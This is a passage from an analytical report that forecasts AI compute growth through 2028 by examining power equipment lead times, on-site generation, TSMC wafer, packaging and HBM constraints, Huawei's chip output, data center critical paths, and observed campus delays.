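Transformer manufacturing capacity also seems large enough to support a lot of AI growth. Rystad Energy expects manufacturers to add nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of capacity in 2026 (a gigavolt-ampere is roughly a gigawatt). Invezz's *US data center electrical equipment market to reach $65B by 2030* (2026) reports a Wood Mackenzie forecast that US data centers will grow from 24 gigawatts in 2026 to 110 in 2030, or about 21.5 a year. If each gigawatt of data centers required four gigavolt-amperes of equipment between the power plant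 and the rack, this growth would use about 86 a year, less than half of the capacity added in 2026 alone. Utilities, factories and power plants will want much of the rest, and not every manufacturer makes the right type of transformer. But the comparison suggests that data center owners, who can pay more than most other buyers, are limited more by delivery times than by a fixed cap on supply.

### Generating power on site

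Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* identified 46 US data centers, with 56 gigawatts of combined capacity, whose developers planned to build their own power plants. Developers announced about 90% of these projects in 2025. Cleanview found specific equipment deals at roughly two-thirds of the sites, which would represent about 37 gigawatts if those sites are of average size. POWER Magazine's *From Backup to Prime Power* quotes a similar figure from Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia, who forecast that data centers will probably generate more than 35 gigawatts for themselves by 2030.

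MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* reports that in early December 2026 GE Vernova was selling production slots for large gas turbines in 2030, 2031 and 2032, a wait of roughly three to six years. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* gives two to four years for large turbines, which now looks too short for a new GE Vernova customer.

GE Vernova's figures fit the backlog formula well. The company expects to have at least 150 gigawatts under contract by the end of 2027 and to be able to make 30 gigawatts a year by 2030. Dividing the backlog by that annual capacity gives five years from the end of 2027, and chief executive Scott Strazik said the company would effectively have sold out through 2032.

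Up to 60 of those 150 gigawatts would be slot reservations, which are less firm than orders. If customers gave up half of those reservations, the wait would shorten by a year. But the company is still signing contracts faster than it can build. It expected 15 to 20 gigawatts of new contracts in the fourth quarter of 2026, while even its planned 2030 output is 7.5 gigawatts a quarter.

Data centers also compete with utilities for gas turbines. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply chain bottlenecks threaten US data centre power ambitions* estimates that the United States receives about 10 gigawatts of turbines a year, while 14 large utilities have committed to supplying 64 gigawatts. At that rate, delivering the turbines for those commitments alone would take more than six years.

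Many developers therefore choose smaller or older machines. Reciprocating engines, which work like very large truck engines, have lead times of one to three years, according to Foley & Lardner. Other developers use aeroderivative turbines, whose designs come from aircraft engines, or generators mounted on trailers. Cleanview reports that these machines let many sites install power within a year or two, but they are less efficient and their electricity costs much more.

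AI operators can usually afford the extra cost of on-site power. A one-gigawatt site running at full load uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year, so if on-site power cost $50 more per megawatt-hour than grid power, the operator would pay about $440 million more a year. That is less than 4% of a year's rent on the site's computing capacity. If the operator already has chips to install, opening a year earlier would therefore cover the extra cost many times over.

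To be reliable, a site without a grid connection also has to pay for its own spare capacity. A one-gigawatt site with four 250-megawatt turbines needs a fifth turbine, or 25% more capacity, to keep running when one stops. A site with a hundred 10-megawatt engines could cover ten simultaneous failures with ten spares, which add only 10%. Needing less spare capacity partly makes up for the engines' lower efficiency.

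Permitting can use up some of the time saved. Gas turbines and engines need air-quality permits, and engines can emit more per megawatt-hour than turbines. A site that wants the grid as a backup still has to deal with its utility. *Data Center Private Power* (Farney, 2026) describes regulators and utilities still working out the terms of that access and who pays for it.

Fuel cells produce electricity from natural gas without burning it, so they emit almost no nitrogen oxides, pollutants that can complicate air permits. Hydrogen Fuel News' *Bloom Energy’s 2026 Data Center Power Report* (2026) gives an installation time of about 90 days and 99.999% uptime (about five minutes of downtime a year). These are claims from a company that sells fuel cells, and the 90 days may not include the wait for the factory to make them. The upfront cost is high, although suppliers can spread it over a long-term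 contract.

Batteries only store power, so they can't replace a generator for long. Most data center battery systems last a few minutes, and some last a couple of hours. Larger systems are most useful at a site with an interruptible grid connection, where they can cover brief cuts in supply.

### Ways to shorten the wait

Developers can order equipment before they have a project. Some buy factory slots at a premium before choosing a site, according to pv magazine. Chevron ordered seven large turbines from GE Vernova about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with their power, Global Data Center Hub reports. If a turbine took four years to arrive and the buyer ordered it two years before announcing the project, a forecaster who counted four years from the announcement would overestimate the delay by two years.

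Refurbished equipment, unlike a reserved slot, adds to the total supply, although the number of suitable used units limits how much it can help.

Patrick Tarver, a broker interviewed in POWER Magazine's article, argues that buyers could get power transformers sooner by looking beyond their usual suppliers. He said he could deliver a standard substation unit of any voltage class 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the drawings, and blamed utilities' approved-vendor lists for longer waits. Tarver profits from such sales, and his figure excludes design time. But his claim is consistent with Rystad's shorter estimates, and a data center developer that buys its own substation equipment can choose suppliers that a utility might not accept.

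Standard designs could shorten the wait. A factory that builds the same unit repeatedly spends less time on engineering, and a developer can reserve a slot without knowing exactly where the unit will go. If one project fails, another can use its equipment. Wood Mackenzie urges utilities to standardise for this reason, and Electrifying Canada proposes that buyers pool their orders so that manufacturers have enough certainty to invest. Both changes require many utilities to agree, so they are unlikely to shorten waits much for equipment ordered in the next year or two.

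## Estimating how fast chip output can grow

In 2024 and 2025 AI developers were mainly short of powered buildings, but in 2026 chips became scarcer, according to Huxiu's *AI芯片荒蔓延，或成中美科技角力最大变量* (2026). Ivan Chiam of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis similarly said there were too few chips for the data centers under construction, Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reports. The rental price of an H100, a chip from 2022, had risen about 30% in roughly half a year.

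A chip spends about half a year in production. Adding production lines to an existing building takes about a year, and building and equipping a new factory takes two to four years.

### Making one accelerator

TSMC builds the processors' circuits layer by layer on a wafer 30 centimeters across. This typically takes about three months for an advanced chip. TSMC then tests the wafer and cuts it into processors, called dies. Meanwhile, a memory maker stacks dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, to make HBM.

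TSMC's advanced packaging process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the processor dies and HBM side by side on an interposer, a thin silicon layer with dense wiring. Epoch AI estimates that testing and cutting take one to four weeks, and that packaging, assembly and final tests then take about eight weeks.

| Step | Time in production | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafer | About 3 months | About a year in a finished building, 2–4 years without one |
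| HBM | Made in parallel | About a year in a finished building, 2–4 years without one |
| Testing and cutting the wafer | 1–4 weeks | About a year |
| Packaging, assembly and final tests | About 8 weeks | About a year |

A wafer started in December 2026 therefore becomes a finished accelerator in about May or June 2027. This delay limits growth only if it lengthens, and testing is taking longer. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long. Each testing machine then handles fewer chips, so manufacturers need more machines to keep output constant.

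### Adding lines and building factories

Packaging capacity has grown quickly because TSMC can add lines without building a new wafer factory. Based on the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, CoWoS packaging capacity rose from 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025.

Tom's Hardware reports that equipment for these lines used to arrive in three to six months and now takes up to eight. TSMC then has to install and test it, so a year from order to output is a reasonable estimate. By July 2026 TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first planned, and it reportedly stopped bargaining for discounts to get its tools on time. Bringing in a new supplier takes longer. GlobalFoundries agreed in October 2026 to make interposers for TSMC in the United States, but does not expect to raise production until the first half of 2028.

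The best data on new factories come from *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It covers about 635 chip factories built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, they took 682 days, or about 22 months, to go from the start of construction to the start of production.

| Region | Average, 1990–2020 | Average, 2010–2020 |
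|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days | – |
| South Korea | 620 days | – |
| Taiwan | 654 days | 642 days |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 days | – |
| China | 701 days | 675 days |
| Americas | 736 days | 918 days (United States only) |
| Southeast Asia | 781 days | – |

American chip factories took an average of 665 days to build in the 1990s. More recent ones have taken longer, which VerWey attributes partly to permitting. The recent American figure is based on only 22 factories, while the Chinese figure is based on 95.

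These averages probably understate the wait for a leading-edge factory. They leave out permitting before construction and the time from first production to full output. The sample also includes only factories that were producing by December 2020, so it misses slow projects that began late in the 2010s. But VerWey also excludes expansions of existing sites, which TSMC often uses and which may be faster.

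TSMC's first factory in Arizona shows how much time the averages can leave out. The company began construction in April 2021 and moved in the first production tools about 20 months later, in December 2022. Installing and testing the tools took almost two more years, and volume production started in the fourth quarter of 2024. TrendForce reports that the project fell a year behind its original target, and that Intel's factory in Ohio and Samsung's in Texas were also delayed.

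The second Arizona factory should take less time to equip. TSMC had finished the building by April 2026 and expects volume production in the second half of 2027, according to UDN's *供不應求 台積電3奈米全球大擴產 衝刺先進封裝*. That is a gap of 15 to 20 months. A forecaster can therefore learn more about the next two years by counting finished buildings than by tracking announcements of new sites.

If TSMC started building a factory in December 2026, production would begin in about September 2028 at Taiwan's recent average pace, in mid-2029 at the American average, or in mid-2030 at the pace of the first Arizona factory. So nearly all wafers for AI chips through 2028 will have to come from factories that already exist or are under construction.

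TSMC built or converted nine factory phases a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. It has spent nearly $240 billion on capacity over the past decade, and Huxiu reports that it plans another five factories costing $165 billion. Most new AI chips are made with TSMC's 3-nanometer process. The company plans to start volume production with that process at another factory in Taiwan in the first half of 2027 and at one in Japan in 2028, although Tom's Hardware described construction in Japan as stalled. TSMC also plans to raise capacity for its newer 2-nanometer process by 70% a year through 2028.

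### Which step limits output in late 2026

The tightest step in chip production has changed several times. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* identifies packaging as the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by HBM through the rest of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor wafers.

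Wafers became much scarcer in 2026, when Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all moved major chips to TSMC's 3-nanometer process. SemiAnalysis expected TSMC to run those lines above 100% of normal capacity in the second half of the year, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. Maruccia reports in *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* that TSMC also turned down Nvidia's and Broadcom's requests for more chips.

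TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that the company could meet only about a third of demand for its most advanced chips. This probably overstates the shortage, since customers who expect rationing may ask for more than they need, as buyers of power transformers do. But TSMC is very likely short of capacity, because it is turning away Nvidia.

Past caution about investment explains much of the shortage. TSMC's capital spending was below its 2022 peak in 2023 and 2024 and did not pass it until 2025. Because factories take years to build, that low spending limits output in 2026 and 2027.

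HBM supply is nearly as tight. Memory makers also cut investment in 2023 and 2024, and SK Hynix expects that the shortage may last until 2030, Huxiu reports. The HBM market almost doubled from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, although some of the growth may reflect higher prices. HBM now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Venkat Somala of Epoch AI.

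Packaging is also under strain again. TSMC is considering raising CoWoS prices by 10% to 20%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?*. Broadcom has had trouble getting enough substrates, the boards that sit under the finished package, and plans to start using its own substrate plant in Singapore in fiscal 2027.

Lithography machines are more likely to limit output later in the decade. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel that ASML would be the main constraint on AI compute by 2030. New factories need ASML's machines only once their buildings are ready, so a shortage would appear after the current wave of construction. If ASML shipped the same number of machines every year, wafer capacity would grow by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth would fall.

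The most likely limit on chip output in late 2026 is the supply of 3-nanometer wafers, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) close behind. TSMC could not make many more accelerators if only one of these shortages eased. The HBM shortage may last longer, because TSMC has several wafer factories opening in 2027, while SK Hynix does not expect memory supply to improve soon.

### Separating more chips from better chips

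Growth in computing capacity sold equals growth in the number of chips multiplied by growth in computing power per chip. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100-equivalents. Compute doubled while the number of chips rose 1.65-fold, so the average chip became 1.21 times as powerful and most of the growth came from making more chips.

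The split can be very different for other companies and periods:

| Case | More chips | Better chips | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's TPUs, second to third quarter of 2026 | 1.65× | 1.2× | 2.0× |
| Nvidia and Google, first quarter of 2023 to first quarter of 2024 | 3.7× | 1.6× | 5.9× |
| Nvidia, 2025 to 2026 | 1.3× | about 2.1× | about 2.8× |

The second row comes from Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates. The third comes from comparing Epoch's estimates of 4.5 million Nvidia chips in 2025 and 5.9 million in 2026, on the assumption that Nvidia supplied a little over 60% of the roughly 13 million H100-equivalents sold in 2025. The 2026 figure is partly a forecast and depends on how many Rubin chips Nvidia ships by the end of the year.

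A better chip often contains more silicon, so a forecaster can't assume that higher performance per chip requires no extra silicon. Blackwell, for instance, joins two large processor dies in one package. A new manufacturing process increases transistor density by only 15% to 20% every three years, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*, or about 5% to 6% a year. Better designs improve performance further. Rubin, for example, moves the circuits for communication onto separate dies, leaving more of the main dies for arithmetic. But designers also rely heavily on larger packages.

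TSMC measures package size in reticles. One reticle is 858 square millimeters, the largest area a lithography machine can print in one step. TSMC now makes packages of about 5.5 reticles and plans 9.5 in 2027 and 14 in 2028. The 14-reticle package would use about 2.5 times as much interposer area as today's, and fewer than six would fit on a wafer. A forecast for 2028 that assumed today's number of chips per wafer and the larger package's performance for each chip would therefore be far too high.

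Because of these physical limits, it is more useful to estimate growth in wafers and in compute per wafer. Nvidia's unit count grew by only 31% in 2026, but its need for wafers, HBM or packaging may have grown by more.

### Taking capacity from other products

Chipmakers can still switch more production lines to AI, as they did after 2022. SemiAnalysis expects AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers to rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027. That would increase the number of these wafers available for AI by more than 40%, even if TSMC added no capacity.

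Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's 3-nanometer output rose by a third between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025. The table is based on the assumptions that total output keeps growing at this rate and that AI takes all of it from 2028. The second assumption is extreme, but it helps show when AI can no longer gain from switching output away from other uses.

| Year | Total 3-nanometer wafers (2026 = 100) | AI share | Wafers for AI | Growth in wafers for AI |
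|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 60% | 60 | – |
| 2027 | 133 | 86% | 115 | 1.9× |
| 2028 | 178 | 100% | 178 | 1.6× |
| 2029 | 237 | 100% | 237 | 1.3× |

By 2029, the number of wafers used for AI chips can grow only as fast as total wafer output. But AI chip designers will move to newer processes, where they can start taking capacity from phone makers again. Nvidia plans to use TSMC's 1.6-nanometer-class process for its Feynman chips in 2028. That process shares capacity with the 2-nanometer lines, which customers have already booked until 2028, so AI chip designers may be slow to take capacity from phone makers there.

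Smartphones are the main source of spare wafers. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the 3-nanometer wafers now used for phones could make about 700,000 more Rubin chips, equal to 12% of Nvidia's expected 2026 output. The memory shortage helps free these wafers, because expensive memory reduces phone sales.

Memory makers are similarly switching from ordinary DRAM to HBM, but this switch hurts other buyers more. A gigabyte of HBM uses about three times as much wafer area as one of ordinary DRAM, and the ratio could approach four with the next generation. AI is already the largest market for DRAM. Huxiu reports that some DRAM prices rose more than 600% in 2025 and cites forecasts that PC sales would shrink by 11% and smartphone sales by 13% in 2026. As those markets shrink, memory makers have less capacity left to convert.

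Manufacturers can also get more chips from their existing plants. TSMC is moving some steps of 3-nanometer production to other factories and converting space in two old plants that make less advanced chips. Reducing defects would increase the number of usable chips per wafer, but there is little to gain in packaging, because TSMC reports that over 98% of its 5.5-reticle packages already work.

### Huawei's output without advanced tools

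Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, can't use most of these methods. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* notes that US export controls bar Chinese firms from using overseas factories for advanced AI chips. The controls also restrict China's purchases of HBM and advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI estimates in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so they amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with Nvidia's 23 million.

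HBM is Huawei's tightest limit. Epoch AI estimates its 2026 production by the type of memory available:

| Source of memory | Chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably made in China | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled, or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly bought 7 million Samsung HBM chips in the month before the United States restricted such sales in December 2024, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its remaining stock in 2026. Each of the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, so together they equal only about 0.5% of Nvidia's output.

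Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is growing quickly, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable HBM to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to rise from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia about 220 times Huawei's total compute output in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

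Older lithography machines explain part of the gap in performance. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process used for Rubin. SMIC could print finer circuits by exposing each layer several times, but this would reduce output and raise costs.

Defects also limit how large Huawei can make its dies. Its 2025 chip used two dies of about 665 square millimeters, while the 2026 model uses two of about 400, probably because more of the smaller ones work. If fatal defects were spread at random and averaged one per 500 square millimeters, about 26% of the larger dies would work and 45% of the smaller ones. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits to fit more transistors into the same area, but its first AI chip built this way is due in 2030.

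Huawei matters a lot for forecasts of Chinese compute but very little for the world total. Doubling its 2026 output would add less than 4% to the combined compute of Nvidia and Huawei.

### Projecting output to 2028

CoWoS capacity is a useful measure of future AI chip output because nearly all leading AI chips need CoWoS packaging and they use most of the capacity. Published plans differ. Tom's Hardware gives more than 106,000 wafers a month for 2026 and a target of 227,000 for 2027, while Asianet Newsable gives more than 130,000 and 200,000 for the same years. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* cites Taiwanese press reports of 260,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028.

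The table uses these as year-end figures, takes the midpoint where they differ, and averages each year's starting and ending capacity. In 2025, sales of AI compute grew 2.7-fold while average packaging capacity grew 2.1-fold, so compute per packaging wafer rose by a factor of about 1.3. If total sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, the factor will be slightly over 1.4. The projections use factors of 1.3 to 1.45.

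| Year | Average CoWoS capacity, wafers a month | Growth in capacity | Growth in AI compute sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 54,000 | 2.1× | 2.7× |
| 2026 | 94,000 | 1.7× | about 2.5× (assumed) |
| 2027 | 166,000 | 1.8× | 2.3–2.6× |
| 2028 | 237,000 | 1.4× | 1.9–2.1× |

The projection for 2027 looks consistent with wafer supply, since the supply of 3-nanometer wafers for AI could grow about 1.9-fold that year. The slowdown in 2028 is less certain because TSMC can still order more packaging equipment in 2027. Estimates of its packaging capacity at the end of 2026 have already risen to 106,000–130,000 wafers a month, from the 90,000–110,000 that Epoch AI used. Intel's competing packaging process could also add the equivalent of 40,000–45,000 wafers a month in 2028, up from 15,000–20,000 in 2027, which would raise growth in 2028 to 2.0–2.2 times.

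Broadcom expects faster growth. According to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028*, it forecasts that its revenue from AI chips will double to about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and double again to $230 billion in 2028, and it has secured the wafers, substrates and memory to meet those targets. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year. If that continued for Broadcom's products, the compute it sells would roughly triple each year. Some of this growth would probably come from supply that other chip designers wanted, so the whole industry can't be expected to grow as fast.

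Reasonable central estimates are that chip output will grow 2.4 times in 2027 and 2 times in 2028. HBM is the main reason growth could be lower, because new packaging lines can't produce accelerators without it.

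## Turning the separate waits into a date for new capacity

A data center can open once everything it needs is ready. Steps that run at the same time take as long as the longest of them, while the durations of steps that must follow one another add up. The longest chain of dependent steps sets the earliest opening date, and project planners call it the critical path.

### The critical path of a one-gigawatt campus

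Suppose a developer without land decides in December 2026 to build a one-gigawatt campus in PJM's region. A guaranteed grid connection takes three years, large power transformers take 30 months, and switchgear and pad-mount transformers take 18. Epoch AI assumes that the fit-out, from finishing a building's roof to switching on its computers, takes 150 days. The other times in the table are assumptions. A year of construction plus the fit-out comes to 17 months, within the 12 to 18 months that the data firm Sightline Climate calls typical in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

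In one version of the project, the developer orders everything at the start. In the other, the developer has already reserved factory slots, so the electrical equipment arrives within a year, and gas engines and small turbines power the site until the grid connection is ready.

| Step | Has to follow | Months needed | Month ready, everything ordered at the start | Month ready, slots reserved and on-site power |
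|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and local permits | – | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Buildings, up to the roof | Land | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| Cooling equipment | – | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Switchgear and pad-mount transformers | – | 18 | 18 | 12 |
| Chips | – | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Fit-out | Buildings, cooling, switchgear, chips | 5 | 23 | 23 |
| Power transformers | – | 30 | 30 | 12 |
| Substation | Land, power transformers | 3 | 33 | 15 |
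| Grid connection | Land by month 12, when PJM takes applications | 36 | 36 | Not needed to open |
| On-site generators | – | 18 | – | 18 |
| Opening | All of the above | – | 36 | 23 |

If the developer orders everything at the start, the campus opens in December 2029, when the grid connection is ready. The nine waits overlap, so adding them up would wrongly give 134 months, or more than 11 years.

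Speeding up a step helps only if it is on the critical path, and only until another step becomes the slowest. The buildings could take 13 months longer without delaying the opening. An interruptible grid connection would be ready a year sooner, but the campus would open only three months sooner, because the substation won't be ready until month 33.

With reserved slots and on-site power, the campus opens in November 2028. The critical path then runs through land, construction and fit-out, so a faster builder could save up to five months.

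Dates calculated this way tend to be too early, even if the estimate for each step is right on average. Suppose the grid connection, the substation and the buildings each have an even chance of being ready by a certain month, and their delays are unrelated. The chance that all three are ready by then is one in eight. For the campus to have an even chance of opening by that month, each step would need a 79% chance of being finished by then.

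On-site power can also add steps to the critical path. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes a New Mexico campus in Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. When the campus's gas turbines could not get air permits in time, Oracle applied to use fuel cells, which emit less but needed the same new gas pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators opened a full review in May 2026. SemiAnalysis, which published the article, moved its estimate of the campus's first power from 2027 to 2029.

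### Build times of real campuses

Epoch AI tracks large AI data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements. The table combines dates from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, about SpaceXAI's campus in Memphis, and its record of Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas. The brackets show months since land clearing.

| Campus | Land clearing | First capacity | About 500,000 H100-equivalents | About 1 million H100-equivalents |
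|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 (8 months) | April 2026 (13 months) | June 2026 (15 months) |
| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 (16 months) | May 2026 (24 months) | About November 2026 (29 months) |

Colossus 2 grew from about 278,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 to 1.1 million by mid-June 2026, about two weeks earlier than Epoch AI had projected. Abilene's last date is less certain. According to the trade directory Baxtel, Oracle said in September that it had received six of the eight buildings. The latest high-resolution image that Epoch AI lists is from July.

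Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which serves Anthropic, has also grown in stages. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and 690,000 in March 2026, and expects it to reach 1.7 million in early 2028.

With on-site power, the example project takes 17 months from land clearing to opening. Colossus 2 and Abilene's first building took about as long, but all of Abilene took a year longer. Abilene's capacity came online an average of 25 months after land clearing. If land and permits take another six months, a well-prepared developer should therefore expect first capacity about two years after deciding to build, and the full gigawatt after two to three years.

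These campuses opened sooner than the quoted waits for some of their components would suggest. Bloomberg, cited in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, compared waits of up to five years for power transformers with data center build times of under 18 months. The wait and the build usually start at different times. Large cloud companies now order transformers and switchgear while still planning a project, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues.

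Builders also buy from Chinese manufacturers and use prefabricated sections, which need less skilled labor on site. They can also open a campus in stages, because the first building needs only part of the equipment. Colossus 2 has no utility power, according to Cleanview, so it did not have to wait for a grid connection. SpaceXAI installed the site's gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner.

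Counting from land clearing leaves out earlier work. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that it can take more than four years from buying the land to delivering a data center.

The best-known campuses are also among the fastest, so they are a poor guide to the average project. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The one-year figure was the developer's own projection for Colossus 2, which took about 15 months. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists five campuses of 1.2 to 2.2 gigawatts that started between mid-2025 and early 2026. It projects that all five will be completed in the fourth quarter of 2028, about three years after they started. Because the date is the same for every site, it may reflect the program's overall target more than individual construction schedules.

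### The largest single site

Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is a growth rate of 3.3 times a year, with a range of 2.3 to 5.1 allowing for errors in its estimates. The record for power, measured as the electricity available to servers and other computing equipment, doubled every ten months, or 2.3 times a year. The rest of the growth in computing capacity came from chips that do more computing per watt.

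Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Its capacity estimates from late November make it possible to check the nearer projections:

| Campus | Projected in June 2026 | Estimate in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 740,000 by June 14 | 769,000; arrival date unclear |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 820,000 by June 21 | 818,000; about four months late |
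| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.1 million by July 1 | 1.48 million; met the June projection early |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 1 million by October 1 | 770,000; missed |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | 1 million by November 1 | 1.02 million; apparently met |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 990,000 by November 15 | Below 769,000; missed |

The New Carlisle delay assumes that the expansion opened on October 19, the date Epoch AI gave in September.

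The expected pause in the record has not started yet, because Colossus 2 kept growing. If the record had doubled every seven months since August 2024, it would have reached about 1.4 million in late November, slightly below the actual figure. In August, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.8 million in February 2027, which would also be close to the trend. If it does, the pause could last from then until about October 2027, when Epoch AI projected that Google's Goodnight campus would reach 2 million.

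The evidence for a longer slowdown in power is weaker. The three record sites that Epoch AI projects for 2028 would each have about half the power the trend predicts. But the trend rests on only six records, three of them from New Carlisle.

Even if the record paused, total capacity could keep growing at smaller sites. In June, Epoch AI projected that more than 6 million H100-equivalents would open at other tracked sites between July 2026 and September 2027, more than the 5.2 million that all its tracked sites had in March. The tracked sites held only 26% of the world's AI compute in March. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts their share at 44% by September, after Epoch AI had added more sites. Colossus 2 held only about 5% of the world's AI compute in June.

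The record matters more for very large training runs, but it is still an imperfect measure because developers can link several campuses for one run or split one campus among many jobs.

### How often projects are late

In November 2025, Epoch AI projected when five campuses would each reach one gigawatt of total power. Its later estimates count only the power for computing equipment. Adding Epoch AI's usual allowance of 20% to 40% for cooling and other overhead gives the following results:

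| Campus | Date projected for one gigawatt | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | Not by late November |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | Not by late November |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | Between September and November 2026 |

All five sites were late, by two months to more than eight, with a median of about four. Part of the apparent delay may come from revised estimates of how much power the sites use, since Epoch AI had called Fairwater Atlanta a borderline case. Later phases have slipped too. Between November 2025 and September 2026, Epoch AI moved its projected completion date for Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin campus from September 2027 to May 2028. A forecaster should add about four months to the projected date of a large campus already well under construction, and should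 treat a delay of eight months as plausible.

New developers can miss their targets by much more. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a New Jersey site where the developer DataOne promised its customer, Nebius, 100 megawatts by the end of 2025. By mid-December, only about 25 megawatts were running. The first 50-megawatt building took 10 or 11 months instead of the planned four, which was still fast by industry standards.

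According to the energy news site Latitude Media, Sightline Climate found that 26% of the 110 data center projects due in 2025 were late. For 2026, Sightline expected 30% to 50% of large projects to be delayed. Developers had planned at least 16 gigawatts worldwide, but only 5 gigawatts were under construction in February. Bloomberg reported in April that nearly half of the US projects planned for the year would be delayed or canceled, according to Semafor's *US data center buildout slows on supply hurdles* (2026).

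Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that the estimate of half relies too much on announcements. They count more than 5 gigawatts under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for sites that large cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for leased sites. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast, and its stability doesn't show that it is accurate.

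But other evidence supports their criticism. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest campuses alone added about 2.7 gigawatts of power capacity for computing between January and late November 2026, or well over 3 gigawatts with cooling. Sightline itself expected more capacity to open in 2026 than the nearly 6 gigawatts that opened in 2025, which would be impossible if its count of 5 gigawatts under construction were complete and nothing else could open in time. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, an article by Arnold from the research firm BloombergNEF, reports more than 23 gigawatts under construction worldwide, although this includes sites due to open in later years.

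The claim that half of US capacity is at risk is therefore plausible for announced projects but too pessimistic for projects under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues suggest taking a project seriously once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of land, a source of power and permits. A forecaster should also check whether the developer has ordered the equipment with the longest lead times.

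If the same share of projects is late every year, capacity is lower but grows at the same rate, as with any constant delay. For example, if planned additions grow 2.5 times a year and a quarter of each year's capacity arrives a year late, deliveries are 85% of the plan every year. If half arrives late, deliveries are 70%.

### Paying for the capacity

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a data center costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, including the chips. Until recently, the largest cloud companies could pay for their data centers with cash from their operations. Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had grown about 70% a year since 2023, while cash from operations had grown about 23%. On those trends, capital spending would exceed cash from operations in about the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that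 this happened in the second quarter.

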